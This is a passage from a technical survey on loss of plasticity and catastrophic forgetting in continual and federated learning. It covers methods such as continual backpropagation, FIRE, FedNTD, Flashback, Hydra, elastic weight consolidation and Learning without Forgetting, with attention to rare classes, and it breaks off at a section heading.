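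*Directions of Curvature* reports that none of these causes (shrinking updates, inactive units, falling rank and growing weights) explains the loss of plasticity in every setting. In the shuffled-digit experiment, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made loss of plasticity worse even though the number of inactive units, the weight size and the rank were about the same as without it.

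### Predicting whether a network can still learn

Researchers often use feature rank or the share of active units to judge whether a network is still plastic. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, proved that a high rank does not guarantee plasticity. In one of their counterexamples, with 100 possible inputs, a network has an effective rank of 98. Its hidden units are active on the 98 inputs for which its output is already correct and inactive on the two for which it is wrong. The gradient is therefore zero, and the network never improves. A sufficiently wide random network would very probably remove almost all of the loss in one step.

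The example is artificial, but it suggests that with long-tailed data, a rank computed mostly from head-class images could be high even if the features barely capture what distinguishes the tail classes.

Wang and colleagues define the quantity worth predicting as the share of the loss $L$ that $k$ further steps of training remove on average:

$$G^{(k)} = \frac{L(\theta_0) - \mathbb{E}\,L(\theta_k)}{L(\theta_0)}.$$

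Their proposed predictor, optimization readiness, uses the gradient $g$ of the loss on the new task and the variance $V$ of that gradient between small batches:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{L}\cdot\frac{\lVert g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2+V}.$$

The first factor is large when the gradient is large relative to the remaining loss. The second is close to 1 when gradients from different batches point in similar directions, and close to 0 when the gradients are mostly noise. If the curvature of the loss is at most $\beta$, a suitable step size guarantees a one-step gain of at least $\mathrm{OR}/(4\beta)$.

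To test the measure, they saved copies of small networks throughout long training and checked how often each diagnostic correctly identified which of two copies would gain more. Guessing would be right about half the time. One task was a slowly changing regression problem and the other used shuffled digits. The table gives the percentage of pairs in the right order:

| Diagnostic | Regression, 1 step | Regression, 100 steps | Digits, 1 step | Digits, 100 steps |
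|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization readiness | 98.7 | 97.7 | 90.6 | 89.9 |
| Effective rank of features | 69.8 | 70.4 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| Rank of the curvature matrix | 73.4 | 74.6 | 82.1 | 71.7 |
| Share of active units | 67.1 | 67.9 | 34.6 | 39.1 |

On the digits, counting active units was worse than guessing. Optimization readiness was the best predictor throughout, but its lead over effective rank shrank to less than three points by 100 steps. Much of its predictive accuracy seems to come from using the new task's labels. When networks trained on shuffled digits had to learn shuffled pictures of clothing, readiness ranked 97.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 96.5% for the squared length of the gradient alone.

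The measure needs labelled examples of the new task, and on the digits it was less accurate when computed from fewer examples. It could be unreliable with five images of a tail class. It also predicts only how fast the training loss falls, so it does not directly measure generalization.

### Abrupt and gradual change

Most experiments on loss of plasticity switch abruptly between unrelated tasks. Liu and Mou tested how much of the loss comes from that abruptness. In one experiment, a four-layer network learned random labels for handwritten digits, with new labels for each task. Random labels have no pattern to generalize, so this tests only the network's ability to fit the training data. Without countermeasures, training accuracy fell from 100% to chance after 50 tasks.

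They then made the transition gradual by fading the old labels into equal probabilities for all classes, and then fading in the new labels. When they compared step sizes, accuracy stayed nearly perfect with 50 small steps per transition, while two large steps helped only partly. In another gradual run, performance dropped slightly after task 35. Their explanation is that when the loss function changes only a little at a time, the weights can follow its minimum as it moves instead of ending up in a poor region of a new loss landscape.

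The same idea worked when researchers replaced old examples with new ones a few at a time. A small language model learned a series of ciphers and was scored on how much its output for unseen text overlapped with the correct output. With abrupt changes, the score fell to 20% after 50 tasks, and gradual replacement largely prevented this drop. In an easier test with shuffled images of letters and digits, abrupt changes reduced test accuracy by only about 10% over 100 tasks, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the task.

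Replay also mixes old and new examples. Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) report in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning* that loss of plasticity disappeared in their tests when a transformer, the type of network behind language models, processed stored examples. They suspect that the transformer adapts to examples in its input without needing to change its weights, which would not help an ordinary image classifier. Still, replaying head images would make the switch from head to tail classes less abrupt, as well as protect accuracy on the head classes.

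### Whether larger models avoid the problem

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that represents words. They trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) per language, then repeated the cycle with fresh text up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of each model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's loss on unseen Vietnamese text fell.

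Training on other languages initially helped with Vietnamese, but in every model the trend eventually reversed. The number of language stages $T$ before the reversal grew with the number of parameters $P$ roughly as

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}.$$

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the reversal by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolating to a billion parameters puts the reversal at about 360 stages, or 1.8 trillion tokens, but the largest model tested had only a third as many parameters.

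The effects were small. The loss measure for the 314-million-parameter model improved by just over 1.5% before it began to worsen. In the formula, onset is the turning point, when the model still learns Vietnamese better than it did after the first cycle. The 27-million-parameter model had lost that advantage after 320 billion tokens. When the same model trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, its advantage over its first test lasted until 475 billion tokens, so abrupt changes may speed up the loss of learning ability but are not necessary for it.

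Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer at every stage, so averages carried over from earlier stages cannot explain the decline. Other common explanations, such as growing weights and inactive units, did not track it consistently either. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank between cycles 8 and 20 while learning got worse. The 12-million-parameter model continued to decline after cycle 5 without any rise in inactive units.

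### Continual backpropagation and other repairs

The simplest remedy is to keep the weights small. In Continual ImageNet, a penalty on large weights let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all weights slightly and adds random noise, also worked well there. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the loss of plasticity but did not eliminate it.

Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful hidden units during training. Each update goes as follows:

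1. The network takes an ordinary gradient step.
2. Every hidden unit $i$ gets one update older, and the method revises the unit's utility $u_i$. This is a running average of the size of its output $h_i$ times the total size of its outgoing weights $w_{ik}$:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|.$$

3. In each layer, the method counts the units older than a minimum age and adds a tiny fraction of that number, the replacement rate, to a running total.
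4. When the total exceeds 1, the method picks the unit with the lowest utility among those old enough. It draws new random incoming weights for this unit, sets the outgoing weights to zero, resets its age and utility, and subtracts 1 from the total.

The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it does not disturb the output at first, and the minimum age gives it time to become useful before it can be replaced. On CIFAR-100 the replacement rate was 0.00001, so a layer of 512 units replaced about one unit every 200 updates. Replacing units this way eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment, and the network ended at 76.1% accuracy on all 100 classes.

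The utility score could lead the method to replace units that detect rare classes. A unit that responds only to pangolins, for example, is inactive in most batches, so its average score is low. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) compares each unit's activity with its own normal rate instead of using one threshold for the whole network. That should be safer for units that are useful but rarely active, although both points are inferences that need testing on long-tailed data.

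Lyle and colleagues leave the units in place, keep the weights from growing, and raise the effective learning rate again when the data change, then lower it gradually. On CIFAR-10, this closed the gap between networks that started with part of the data and networks that had all of it throughout. The increase has to be temporary because a high rate helps the network replace old features but prevents fine adjustments.

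### FIRE

Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, reset the weights just before new data arrive, but move them no further than necessary. For each weight matrix $W$, the method looks for the closest matrix $\widetilde W$ whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1:

$$\min_{\widetilde W}\ \lVert W-\widetilde W\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \widetilde W^\top\widetilde W = I.$$

The exact solution is $W(W^\top W)^{-1/2}$, which keeps the matrix's directions but sets all its singular values to 1. If a layer scales one direction by 3 and another by 0.1, both factors become 1, so the layer no longer suppresses signals in the second direction. Under simplifying assumptions, Han and colleagues proved that weights close to this form limit the sharpness of the loss, keep the feature rank high and spread activity more evenly across units.

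Computing the solution exactly is slow, so FIRE approximates it. It divides the matrix by its overall size and then repeatedly replaces each singular value $s$ with $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. FIRE took 0.06 seconds to reset a standard image network, compared with 69 seconds for DASH, a competing method that uses training data to decide which weights to shrink.

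In one test, networks trained on 10% of a dataset for 1,000 epochs and then on all of it for 100. FIRE was more accurate than every alternative on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. DASH was more accurate than FIRE on CIFAR-100, where the network was a small transformer. When new classes arrived in 20 groups, accuracy dropped sharply after each reset with DASH or a full reset, but not with FIRE.

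Continual backpropagation and two other methods that reset individual units did poorly in these experiments. Han and colleagues attribute this to restored ability to fit data doing little for generalization. Differences in training setup may also contribute to the contrast with the earlier CIFAR-100 result, since Dohare and colleagues used a different type of network and, unlike Han and colleagues, randomly varied the training images.

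FIRE offers only limited protection against forgetting. It keeps the weights close to their old values, which limits how much the features can change, but this limit can be loose in deep networks. More importantly, the old data remained available in all of Han and colleagues' experiments, so later training could repair any damage. They did not test FIRE on a network that learns tail classes after the head data are gone.

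### Long-tailed and federated data remain untested

No study appears to have directly tested loss of plasticity on long-tailed or federated data. The main experiments with real classes used equally sized classes with hundreds of images each, so their results may not hold for a class with five images. Most also involved many task changes rather than a single move from head to tail classes.

Federated training changes the data much more often, because each round can bring in different clients with different classes. These changes could gradually reduce plasticity over hundreds of rounds. But averaging the clients' models might limit weight growth or reactivate units that are dead on one client but not on another. To test this directly, researchers could copy the global model at several rounds, train each copy on the same images of rare classes for the same number of updates, and compare its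 training and test accuracy with those of a fresh network trained the same way.

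## Where federated averaging forgets, and how distillation limits it

A federated model can lose much of its accuracy on a class in a single round, whereas loss of plasticity would build up slowly. Aljahdali and colleagues followed individual rounds of federated averaging and found losses both on the clients and at the server. They call it local forgetting when training on a client's data wipes out accuracy on classes the client doesn't hold, and aggregation forgetting when averaging at the server dilutes what individual clients have learned. The next round starts with a different sample of clients, and perhaps none of them holds the forgotten class.

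### What a client loses during local training

Under label skew, a client typically has many examples of some classes, few of others and none of the rest. *FedCC* (2026) calls these the client's majority, minority and missing classes. In an example from *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* (2024), ten clients split the CIFAR-10 training images, and one of them has three majority classes, one minority class and no images from the other six. These terms describe only that client's data, since all CIFAR-10 classes are equally common overall.

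*Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) tested client models immediately after local training. They were more accurate than the global model on their majority classes, much less accurate on their minority classes, and almost never correct on missing classes. *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning* found that such models often mistake minority classes for majority ones. Falling logits for the minority and missing classes, as in sequential training, would produce both patterns, so these results don't show that the models have lost the features for those classes.

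Lee and colleagues looked at the features more directly by recording which class most activates each unit in a layer, then counting how many units kept the same preferred class during local training. In a layer of 128 units, 77% kept the same preferred class when all clients had the same mix of classes, but only 49% did when each client had two slices of data sorted by class. Units can swap roles without losing information, so this doesn't prove that knowledge was lost either. But the server averages the weights position by position, so if a unit responds to dogs on one client and to trucks on another, the averaged unit may respond well to neither.

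### How sampling and averaging erode a class

Suppose that 5 of 100 clients hold pictures of pangolins and the server picks 10 clients per round. The probability that it picks none of the five is

$$\binom{95}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx 0.58.$$

So in about 58% of rounds, every participating client pushes the pangolin logit down. Over 200 rounds, the longest run without a holder would typically last eight or nine rounds.

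Averaging can cancel the gain even when a holder takes part. Say that all ten clients have equally many images, that each holder raises the pangolin logit on pangolin pictures by 2.0, and that each of the other clients lowers it by 0.3. With $h$ holders in the round, the average changes by

$$\frac{2.0\,h-0.3\,(10-h)}{10}=0.23\,h-0.3.$$

| Holders in the round | Share of rounds if 5 of 100 clients hold the class | Change in the average logit |
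|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | −0.30 |
| 1 | 34% | −0.07 |
| 2 | 7% | +0.16 |
| 3 | 0.6% | +0.39 |
| 4 | 0.03% | +0.62 |

The pangolin logit falls in 92% of rounds. If 40 clients held the class, a typical round would include four of them, and the logit would fall in only about 4% of rounds. Because only differences between logits matter, a class also becomes less probable relative to another class when its logit rises by less than the other's.

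The example averages logits, which is the same as averaging weights only if the clients change just the output layer. It also treats the pushes as constant. In practice, as the pangolin logit falls, the network assigns the class less probability, which weakens the downward pushes and strengthens the upward ones. The logit should therefore settle at a low level and jump whenever holders take part. The example also counts clients equally, while the server gives them influence in proportion to their number of images. If the only holder has half as many images as each of the others, the change is −0.18 instead of −0.07.

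A class can be forgotten this way even if the clients hold many images of it in total. In the example with ten clients, one client has 4,342 of the 5,000 images of one class. Whenever the server leaves that client out, the class is rare for that round and its logit will probably fall. A round therefore makes the model worse at a common class when few of the participating clients hold that class, or when the clients that hold it have little data. A truly rare class meets these conditions in most rounds. When 100 clients each hold two slices of CIFAR-10 data sorted by class and ten clients take part in each round, an average of about one of the ten classes is missing from a round.

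Lee and colleagues varied the number of participating clients, which tests how much of the forgetting comes from the changing sample. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.1:

| Clients per round | Accuracy (%) | Final forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 29.4 | 70 |
| 10 | 46.5 | 51 |
| 30 | 53.7 | 39 |
| 50 | 58.7 | 25 |
| 100 | 61.4 | 4 |

When all clients took part in every round, final forgetting almost disappeared, although each client still trained only on its own skewed data. Most of the local losses must therefore have cancelled out in the average. Part of the improvement probably comes from smoother accuracy curves, since an average of 100 models fluctuates less than an average of five, and fluctuations count as losses in final forgetting. The result also depends on how the data are split, as final forgetting was still 30 points at full participation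 when each client had two sorted slices.

### Accuracy inside and outside a client's own distribution

In continual learning, one can compare accuracy on old and new classes. Federated clients may hold any mix of classes, so Lee and colleagues instead weighted accuracy in two ways. The in-local distribution is the client's own class mix, with $p_c$ the share of its images that belong to class $c$. The out-local distribution gives more weight to classes the client has little of:

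$$\tilde p_c=\frac{1-p_c}{K-1}.$$

If there are ten classes and a client's images are 90% dogs and 10% cats, the out-local weights are about 1% for dogs, 10% for cats and 11% for each of the other eight classes.

The experiment ran for 200 rounds with a small network. Ten of 100 clients trained in each round, each making five passes over its local data. After local training, both the clients' models and the averaged model did well on the in-local distributions. Accuracy on the out-local distributions dropped sharply for the clients' models and also fell for the averaged model, so averaging did not restore what the clients had lost.

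Forgetting increased with skew. As $\alpha$ fell from 0.5 to 0.05, final forgetting rose from 28 to 71 points and accuracy fell from 62.5% to 28.2%. The lower final accuracy accounts for about 34 of the 43 additional points of forgetting. The other nine come from higher peak accuracy, which may again be due to a temporary bias toward one class.

Their conclusion that forgetting could be the bottleneck of federated learning needs some qualification. If local forgetting were the main obstacle, longer local training should have made the global model worse. Instead, at an $\alpha$ of 0.1, accuracy rose from 29.8% with one local pass per round to 57.7% with 20. When a tenth of the clients take part in each round, 200 rounds with one local pass amount to only about 20 passes over the whole dataset, so the models trained with one local pass had probably not learned enough. At least in this range,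 the benefit of more local training outweighed the additional forgetting.

### Not-true distillation

The remedy that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2021, FedNTD, changes only the loss on the clients. In ordinary distillation, the client's model trains on its labels and also tries to reproduce the probabilities that the global model gives for the same images. FedNTD leaves the true class out of that comparison. For an image with label $y$, both models' logits go through a softmax over the other classes only:

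$$\tilde q_c=\frac{e^{f_c/\tau}}{\sum_{j\ne y}e^{f_j/\tau}}\qquad (c\ne y).$$

The temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities more even when it is above 1. With $\tilde q^{\,g}$ for the global model and $\tilde q$ for the client's, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{FedNTD}}=-\log p_y+\beta\sum_{c\ne y}\tilde q^{\,g}_c\,\log\frac{\tilde q^{\,g}_c}{\tilde q_c}.$$

The sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the protection, and both $\beta$ and $\tau$ were 1 in the main experiments.

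For a photograph of a dog, the global model might give logits of 2 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for pangolin. Excluding the dog class, the probabilities are 73% for wolf and 27% for pangolin. Local training can raise the dog logit freely, but it incurs a penalty if the gap between the wolf and pangolin logits changes. The client therefore trains on how the global model relates wolves to pangolins without having a picture of either.

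FedNTD leaves the true class out of distillation to preserve plasticity. If the global model gives the correct class a probability of only 9%, ordinary distillation with equal weights on the label and distillation terms and a temperature of 1 has its minimum at $(1+0.09)/2$, or about 55%, so the client learns its own example only halfway. FedNTD's distillation term does not affect the true logit, so training on the label can raise the probability to 100%. Lee and colleagues also show that, summed over a client's data, ordinary distillation weights the true-class part by the in-local distribution and the rest by the out-local distribution. FedNTD keeps only the second part, which emphasizes the classes the client lacks.

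The experiments support this reasoning. When each client held two sorted slices of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 40.1% for federated averaging, 46.2% with ordinary distillation and 52.6% with FedNTD. Mixtures of the two distillation losses gave results in between. At an $\alpha$ of 0.1, ordinary distillation again achieved roughly half of FedNTD's gain over federated averaging. It also left the clients' own models much less accurate on their local class mix, as one would expect if it held back learning.

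FedNTD helped most where skew was strongest. It raised federated averaging's accuracy by 12 points at an $\alpha$ of 0.05 but by fewer than four at 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the gain was under two points at an $\alpha$ of 0.1, and SCAFFOLD, which estimates and corrects each client's drift, did slightly better. But SCAFFOLD was less reliable and ended at chance on CIFAR-10 at an $\alpha$ of 0.05.

FedNTD's penalty cannot keep every decision boundary fixed, because it depends only on the differences among the wrong classes' logits. It stays at zero if all those logits fall by the same amount. A client that holds only dogs could lower every other logit by ten without raising the penalty, although its model would then classify every picture as a dog. FedNTD has to rely on the averaging step to cancel such shifts. It preserves the network's internal organization better than federated averaging does.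 With two sorted slices per client, 84% of the units in the 128-unit layer kept their preferred class from one global model to the next under FedNTD, compared with 61% under federated averaging.

*Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) uses a different method, FedDr+, which freezes the output layer so that clients cannot shift the boundaries by changing its weights or biases. A separate term keeps each client's features close to those of the global model, which protects classes the client never sees.

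Neither approach can supply knowledge that the global model doesn't have. Lee and colleagues warn that a biased global model passes its bias on to the clients. If the global model has never learned to recognize pangolins, a client with no pangolin data won't learn to recognize them either. Their gains were also measured on balanced datasets and may not extend to classes that are rare across all clients.

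### Flashback and label counts

FedNTD trusts the global model equally on every class. Flashback, which Aljahdali and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each model more say on classes it has seen more often. It uses label counts, the number of training examples of each class, as a stand-in for knowledge. If the model in training has seen $\nu^c$ examples of class $c$ and teacher $i$ has seen $\mu_i^c$, the teacher's weight on that class is

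$$\omega_i^c=\frac{\mu_i^c}{\nu^c+\sum_k\mu_k^c}.$$

The remaining weight, $\omega_s^c=\nu^c/(\nu^c+\sum_k\mu_k^c)$, goes to the label. With $p_i^c$ for the teacher's probabilities and $q^c$ for those of the model in training, the loss for an image with label $y$ is

$$\ell_{\text{Flashback}}=-\,\omega_s^y\log q^y+\sum_i\sum_c\omega_i^c\,p_i^c\log\frac{p_i^c}{q^c}.$$

A round has four steps:

1. Each client trains with this loss, with the global model as its only teacher.
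2. The server averages the clients' models as usual.
3. The server trains the average on a small public dataset. The teachers are now the clients' models and the previous global model.
4. The server adds a fraction $\gamma$ of each participant's label counts to the global model's counts. It stops adding a client's counts once they are fully included.

The fraction $\gamma$ controls how quickly clients come to rely on the global model. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.025, so a client had to take part 40 times before its data counted in full. Larger values made training settle early on a poor solution, because clients relied on the global model as a teacher before it had learned much. A value of 0.001 slowed training.

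The public dataset for CIFAR-10 had only 1,125 labelled training images. Flashback needed ten rounds to reach 45.8% accuracy, which is 95% of the target set by Aljahdali and colleagues. FedNTD needed 112 rounds, and federated averaging never reached that accuracy. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each writer is a client, Flashback reached 95% of a higher target in 16 rounds instead of 138. Aljahdali and colleagues report a maximum speed-up of 27 times in the abstract of the later conference version. These figures count only rounds, not the additional training at the server.

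The public images alone do not explain the method's advantage over FedNTD and federated averaging, which did not have them. When Aljahdali and colleagues fine-tuned the averaged model on the same images after every round, without distillation, accuracy soon stopped improving and eventually collapsed. Distilling only on the clients or only at the server also fell well short of the full method. Client-side distillation alone limited local forgetting by preventing the jump in loss that normally follows local training, but averaging the client models still caused too much forgetting.

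Measuring how much knowledge averaging destroys is harder. Aljahdali and colleagues infer aggregation forgetting when the new global model is less accurate on a class than a client's model is. But some of these drops may occur only because averaging removed the client's bias toward its own classes, and per-class accuracy cannot distinguish that from lost knowledge.

Label counts are also a crude measure of what a model has learned, especially for rare classes. The weights compare the models within each class and ignore the total number of examples. A client with no pangolin examples gives full weight to the global model's output for pangolins, even if that model was trained on only five. The counts also don't fall when a model forgets a class.

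*Learning Critically* (2025) instead estimates how credible the global model is on each class and each image. Its method, selective self-distillation, keeps the client's predictions close to the global model's only to the extent that the global model is credible. A client could then learn a rare class freely while the global model is still bad at it.

### When the clients' data change over time

Flashback also assumes that each client's data stay the same. Ojewale, Chis and colleagues (2026), in *FlashbackCL*, point out that a count that can only grow becomes outdated when they don't. If a class disappears from all clients, its old count keeps telling them to preserve it, which can slow down learning of the current classes. They add three components to Flashback:

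- The server multiplies the global counts by 0.97 in every round, so a class that disappears loses half its count in about 23 rounds.
- Each client stores some of its earlier images and replays them. When the store is full, a new image replaces one from the class with the most stored images. If it belongs to that class itself, it enters only with a certain probability.
- The server draws more often on public images of classes that are becoming rarer among the clients.

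The storage rule suits rare classes. A client that has seen thousands of dog images and five pangolin images keeps all five pangolin images until no other class has more stored images. An earlier version that gave priority to classes with low global counts failed because new classes had counts near zero and quickly pushed everything else out.

In the main test, 50 clients trained on CIFAR-10 in five phases of 40 rounds, with two of the ten classes available in each phase. The final test covered all ten. With abrupt changes between phases, average accuracies over three runs were as follows:

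| Method | With public data (%) | Without public data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | does not use it | 15.7 |
| Flashback | 51.9 | 15.9 |
| FlashbackCL | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| Random replay, no distillation | does not use it | 37.4 |

Federated averaging scored below 20%, which is what a model would get by recognizing only the last two of the ten classes. Flashback scored much higher, but it lost its whole advantage without the public images. Those images include all ten classes in every phase, so under drift they work much like replay at the server.

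Ojewale and colleagues consider the balanced storage rule critical because FlashbackCL beat random replay by 19 points, but only FlashbackCL had the public images in that comparison. When neither method had them, the gap was 1.6 points, which is smaller than the variation between runs of random replay. At the paper's settings, each client could also store most or all of its images on average, with room for roughly 800 to 1,000, depending on the storage format, and an average of 975 to store. Balanced storage should matter more when space is short.

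The results also cast doubt on outdated counts as the main problem. In a CIFAR-100 test with two runs per variant, letting the counts decay without replay gave lower accuracy than the original Flashback. This makes sense if the final test includes classes that have disappeared, because the old counts protect those classes. Decay would be more useful if only the current classes mattered.

Without any drift, plain federated averaging reached 30.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.5% for FlashbackCL and 23.0% for Flashback. Ojewale and colleagues attribute this to noise from distillation when there is no forgetting to prevent. But the clients' data were still strongly skewed, so some local forgetting must have occurred. Another possible reason is that the public dataset had only about 12 images per class, which is little to distil from.

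### Forgotten labels in split federated learning

Split federated learning is a variant for devices too weak to train a whole network. Each client trains only the lower layers. It sends their output for a batch of images, along with the labels, to the server, which trains the upper layers. At the end of the round, the server averages the clients' lower layers. But there is only one copy of the upper layers, and the server updates it for one client after another, so the layers closest to the output are trained sequentially in every round.

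Tirana, Tsigkari and colleagues (2025), in *Data Heterogeneity and Forgotten Labels in Split Federated Learning*, found that client order matters a great deal. They gave each client one dominant class, which made up 80% of its CIFAR-10 images in the main tests. The dominant classes of the last clients in the order consistently had the highest accuracy. A small image network reached 43% overall accuracy after 100 rounds, compared with 80% when every client had the same mix of classes.

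The performance gap measures the imbalance between classes as the accuracy of the best class minus the mean accuracy across all classes. It is calculated from a single round, so it can be large even if no class has declined from an earlier peak.

With clients in a fixed order, the performance gap was 29 points when each class had one client. It rose to 43 points when each class had ten clients in a row, because the server trained on one dominant class for longer before moving to the next. Moving more layers to the clients reduced the gap and raised accuracy, because those layers were averaged instead of trained sequentially.

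Their method, Hydra, makes the same replacement only in the last layers. The server groups clients by dominant class and keeps a separate copy of the last few layers for each group. Within a round each copy trains only on its own group, and at the end the server averages all of them into one. The layers between the clients' part and these copies remain shared, and the server still trains them sequentially. With clients in random order and 80% dominance, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

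| Method | Accuracy (%) | Performance gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Split federated learning | 35 | 46 |
| Separate upper layers for each client, then averaged | 55 | 16 |
| MergeSFL, which combines the clients' features in each batch | 65 | 21 |
| Hydra | 66.5 | 13 |

Copying only the last two layers was enough, and for a larger network it worked better than copying more. This agrees with the probing experiments in sequential training, where most of the damage was also near the output. Tirana and colleagues did not probe the features, though, so their results don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from changes in the decision boundaries alone.

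Averaging counters forgetting here, although it dilutes rare classes in ordinary federated training. In the tests with dominant classes, every class was dominant on the same number of clients and all clients trained in every round, so each class was dominant on an equal share of the models being averaged. Hydra's benefit also varied with how the data was split. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 31% to 41% at a Dirichlet $\alpha$ of 0.1, but at 0.3 accuracy stayed at 45%. Using fewer copies than classes saves memory but weakens the protection against forgetting. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 66.5% with ten copies to 57% with five and 47% with two.

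## Methods that protect earlier classes

A federated server can cancel some of its clients' forgetting by averaging their models, but a network trained in one place has no other models to average with and must carry some record of the earlier classes into later training. Different methods keep an importance score for each weight, the old network's outputs, the directions in which its inputs varied, or some of the old examples. Most of these methods were developed in experiments with plenty of data at every stage, and each has its own weakness when the new classes are rare.

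### Elastic weight consolidation

The simplest protection is a penalty on any movement away from the old weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, tried this on handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled differently for each task. A penalty of equal strength on every weight preserved much of the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. Their own method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalizes changes to a weight in proportion to its importance for the old task:

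$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

The penalty acts like springs that tie the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs on the more important weights. If one weight has an importance of 4 and another 0.01, moving the first by 0.1 adds as much to the penalty as moving the second by 2. The method stores each weight's old value and importance, and needs no old data once these are stored.

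The importance $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. It measures how strongly the network's predicted probabilities respond to a small change in weight $i$. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, gives the exact definition:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_y(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

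The Fisher matrix averages over the old images and, for each image, over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. Near a minimum of the old loss, this matrix approximates the loss's curvature, so the penalty roughly estimates how much a change in the weights would raise the old loss.

The inner average requires a separate gradient for every class and every image. Many programs save time by using only the correct label. Van de Ven compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes with separate output layers. Accuracy was 84.9% with the exact calculation, 83.3% with only the correct label and 69.5% without protection. The exact calculation on only 500 images reached 84.6%, so using fewer images seems better than using only the correct label.

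More seriously, the shortcut gives almost no protection to common classes that the network has learned with high confidence, even though later training can still overwrite them. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct class's logit is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to that class. The importance scores therefore contain the factor $(1-p)^2$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% but only 0.0001 at 99%. With the exact calculation, the factor is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 at 99%.

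Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, correct this by reversing the sign of all logits while they compute the importance scores. A confident correct answer then looks like a confident mistake and produces a large gradient. They trained a network on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and then on the other 50 in five stages, without storing any images. Final accuracy was 14.6% with ordinary EWC and 50.2% with the correction. They also found the opposite fault in a related method, Memory Aware Synapses, which protects the weights that produce large negative logits. Those weights hardly affect the probabilities, so protecting them reduces plasticity with little benefit.

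Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to what the penalty preserves. With the shortcut, EWC penalizes changes in each old example's loss, and for a well-fitted example that loss barely changes at first. Wiest instead penalizes how far the output moves in the direction that would change the loss. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$'s loss with respect to the weights and $r_i$ its gradient with respect to the outputs, the importance matrix is

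$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_i\,g_i^{\top}}{\lVert r_i\rVert^2+\tau}.$$

The division gives most examples equal influence, however well the network fits them. The small constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero, but examples with gradients much smaller than $\tau$ still have little influence. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, this change raised accuracy by 2.0 points over ordinary EWC.

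Giving each example equal influence doesn't help protect a rare class from later training. If five of the 1,000 images in a stage show pangolins, they account for only 0.5% of the weight in the average. A third stage could then, with little penalty, overwrite what the network learned about pangolins.

### Learning without Forgetting

Two networks with different weights can give the same answers, so another approach is to preserve the answers. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, do this without any old images:

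1. They run the new images through the old network and record the probabilities it gives to the old classes.
2. They add an output for each new class and train only the weights of these outputs.
3. They then train the whole network to classify the new images correctly while keeping its old-class probabilities on the same images close to the recorded ones.

With $q_c$ for the recorded probability of old class $c$ and $p_c$ for the current one, the loss is

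$$\ell = \ell_{\text{new}} - \lambda_o\sum_{c\ \text{old}} q'_c\log p'_c, \qquad q'_c=\frac{q_c^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}},$$

and $p'_c$ follows from $p_c$ in the same way. At their setting of $T=2$, small probabilities count for more, so the network also has to preserve which wrong answers the old one considered plausible. The only thing to store is one list of probabilities per new image.

The method uses new images to detect changes that would affect old ones. Li and Hoiem acknowledge that the new images may sample the old task's domain poorly. Their experiments added smaller datasets to networks trained on large ones such as ImageNet, which resembles learning the tail after the head, and performance on the old task held up well. But even their smaller datasets, such as PASCAL VOC, have thousands of images. With five photographs of pangolins, the method constrains the network's outputs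 directly on only those five images, and its response to dogs only indirectly.

The method has a second weakness when all classes share one output layer. Its penalty, like that of the federated method FedNTD, doesn't change if all the logits it covers fall by the same amount, so the model can classify old images as new classes. This shift did no harm in Li and Hoiem's experiments because each task had a separate output layer.

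### Gradient projection

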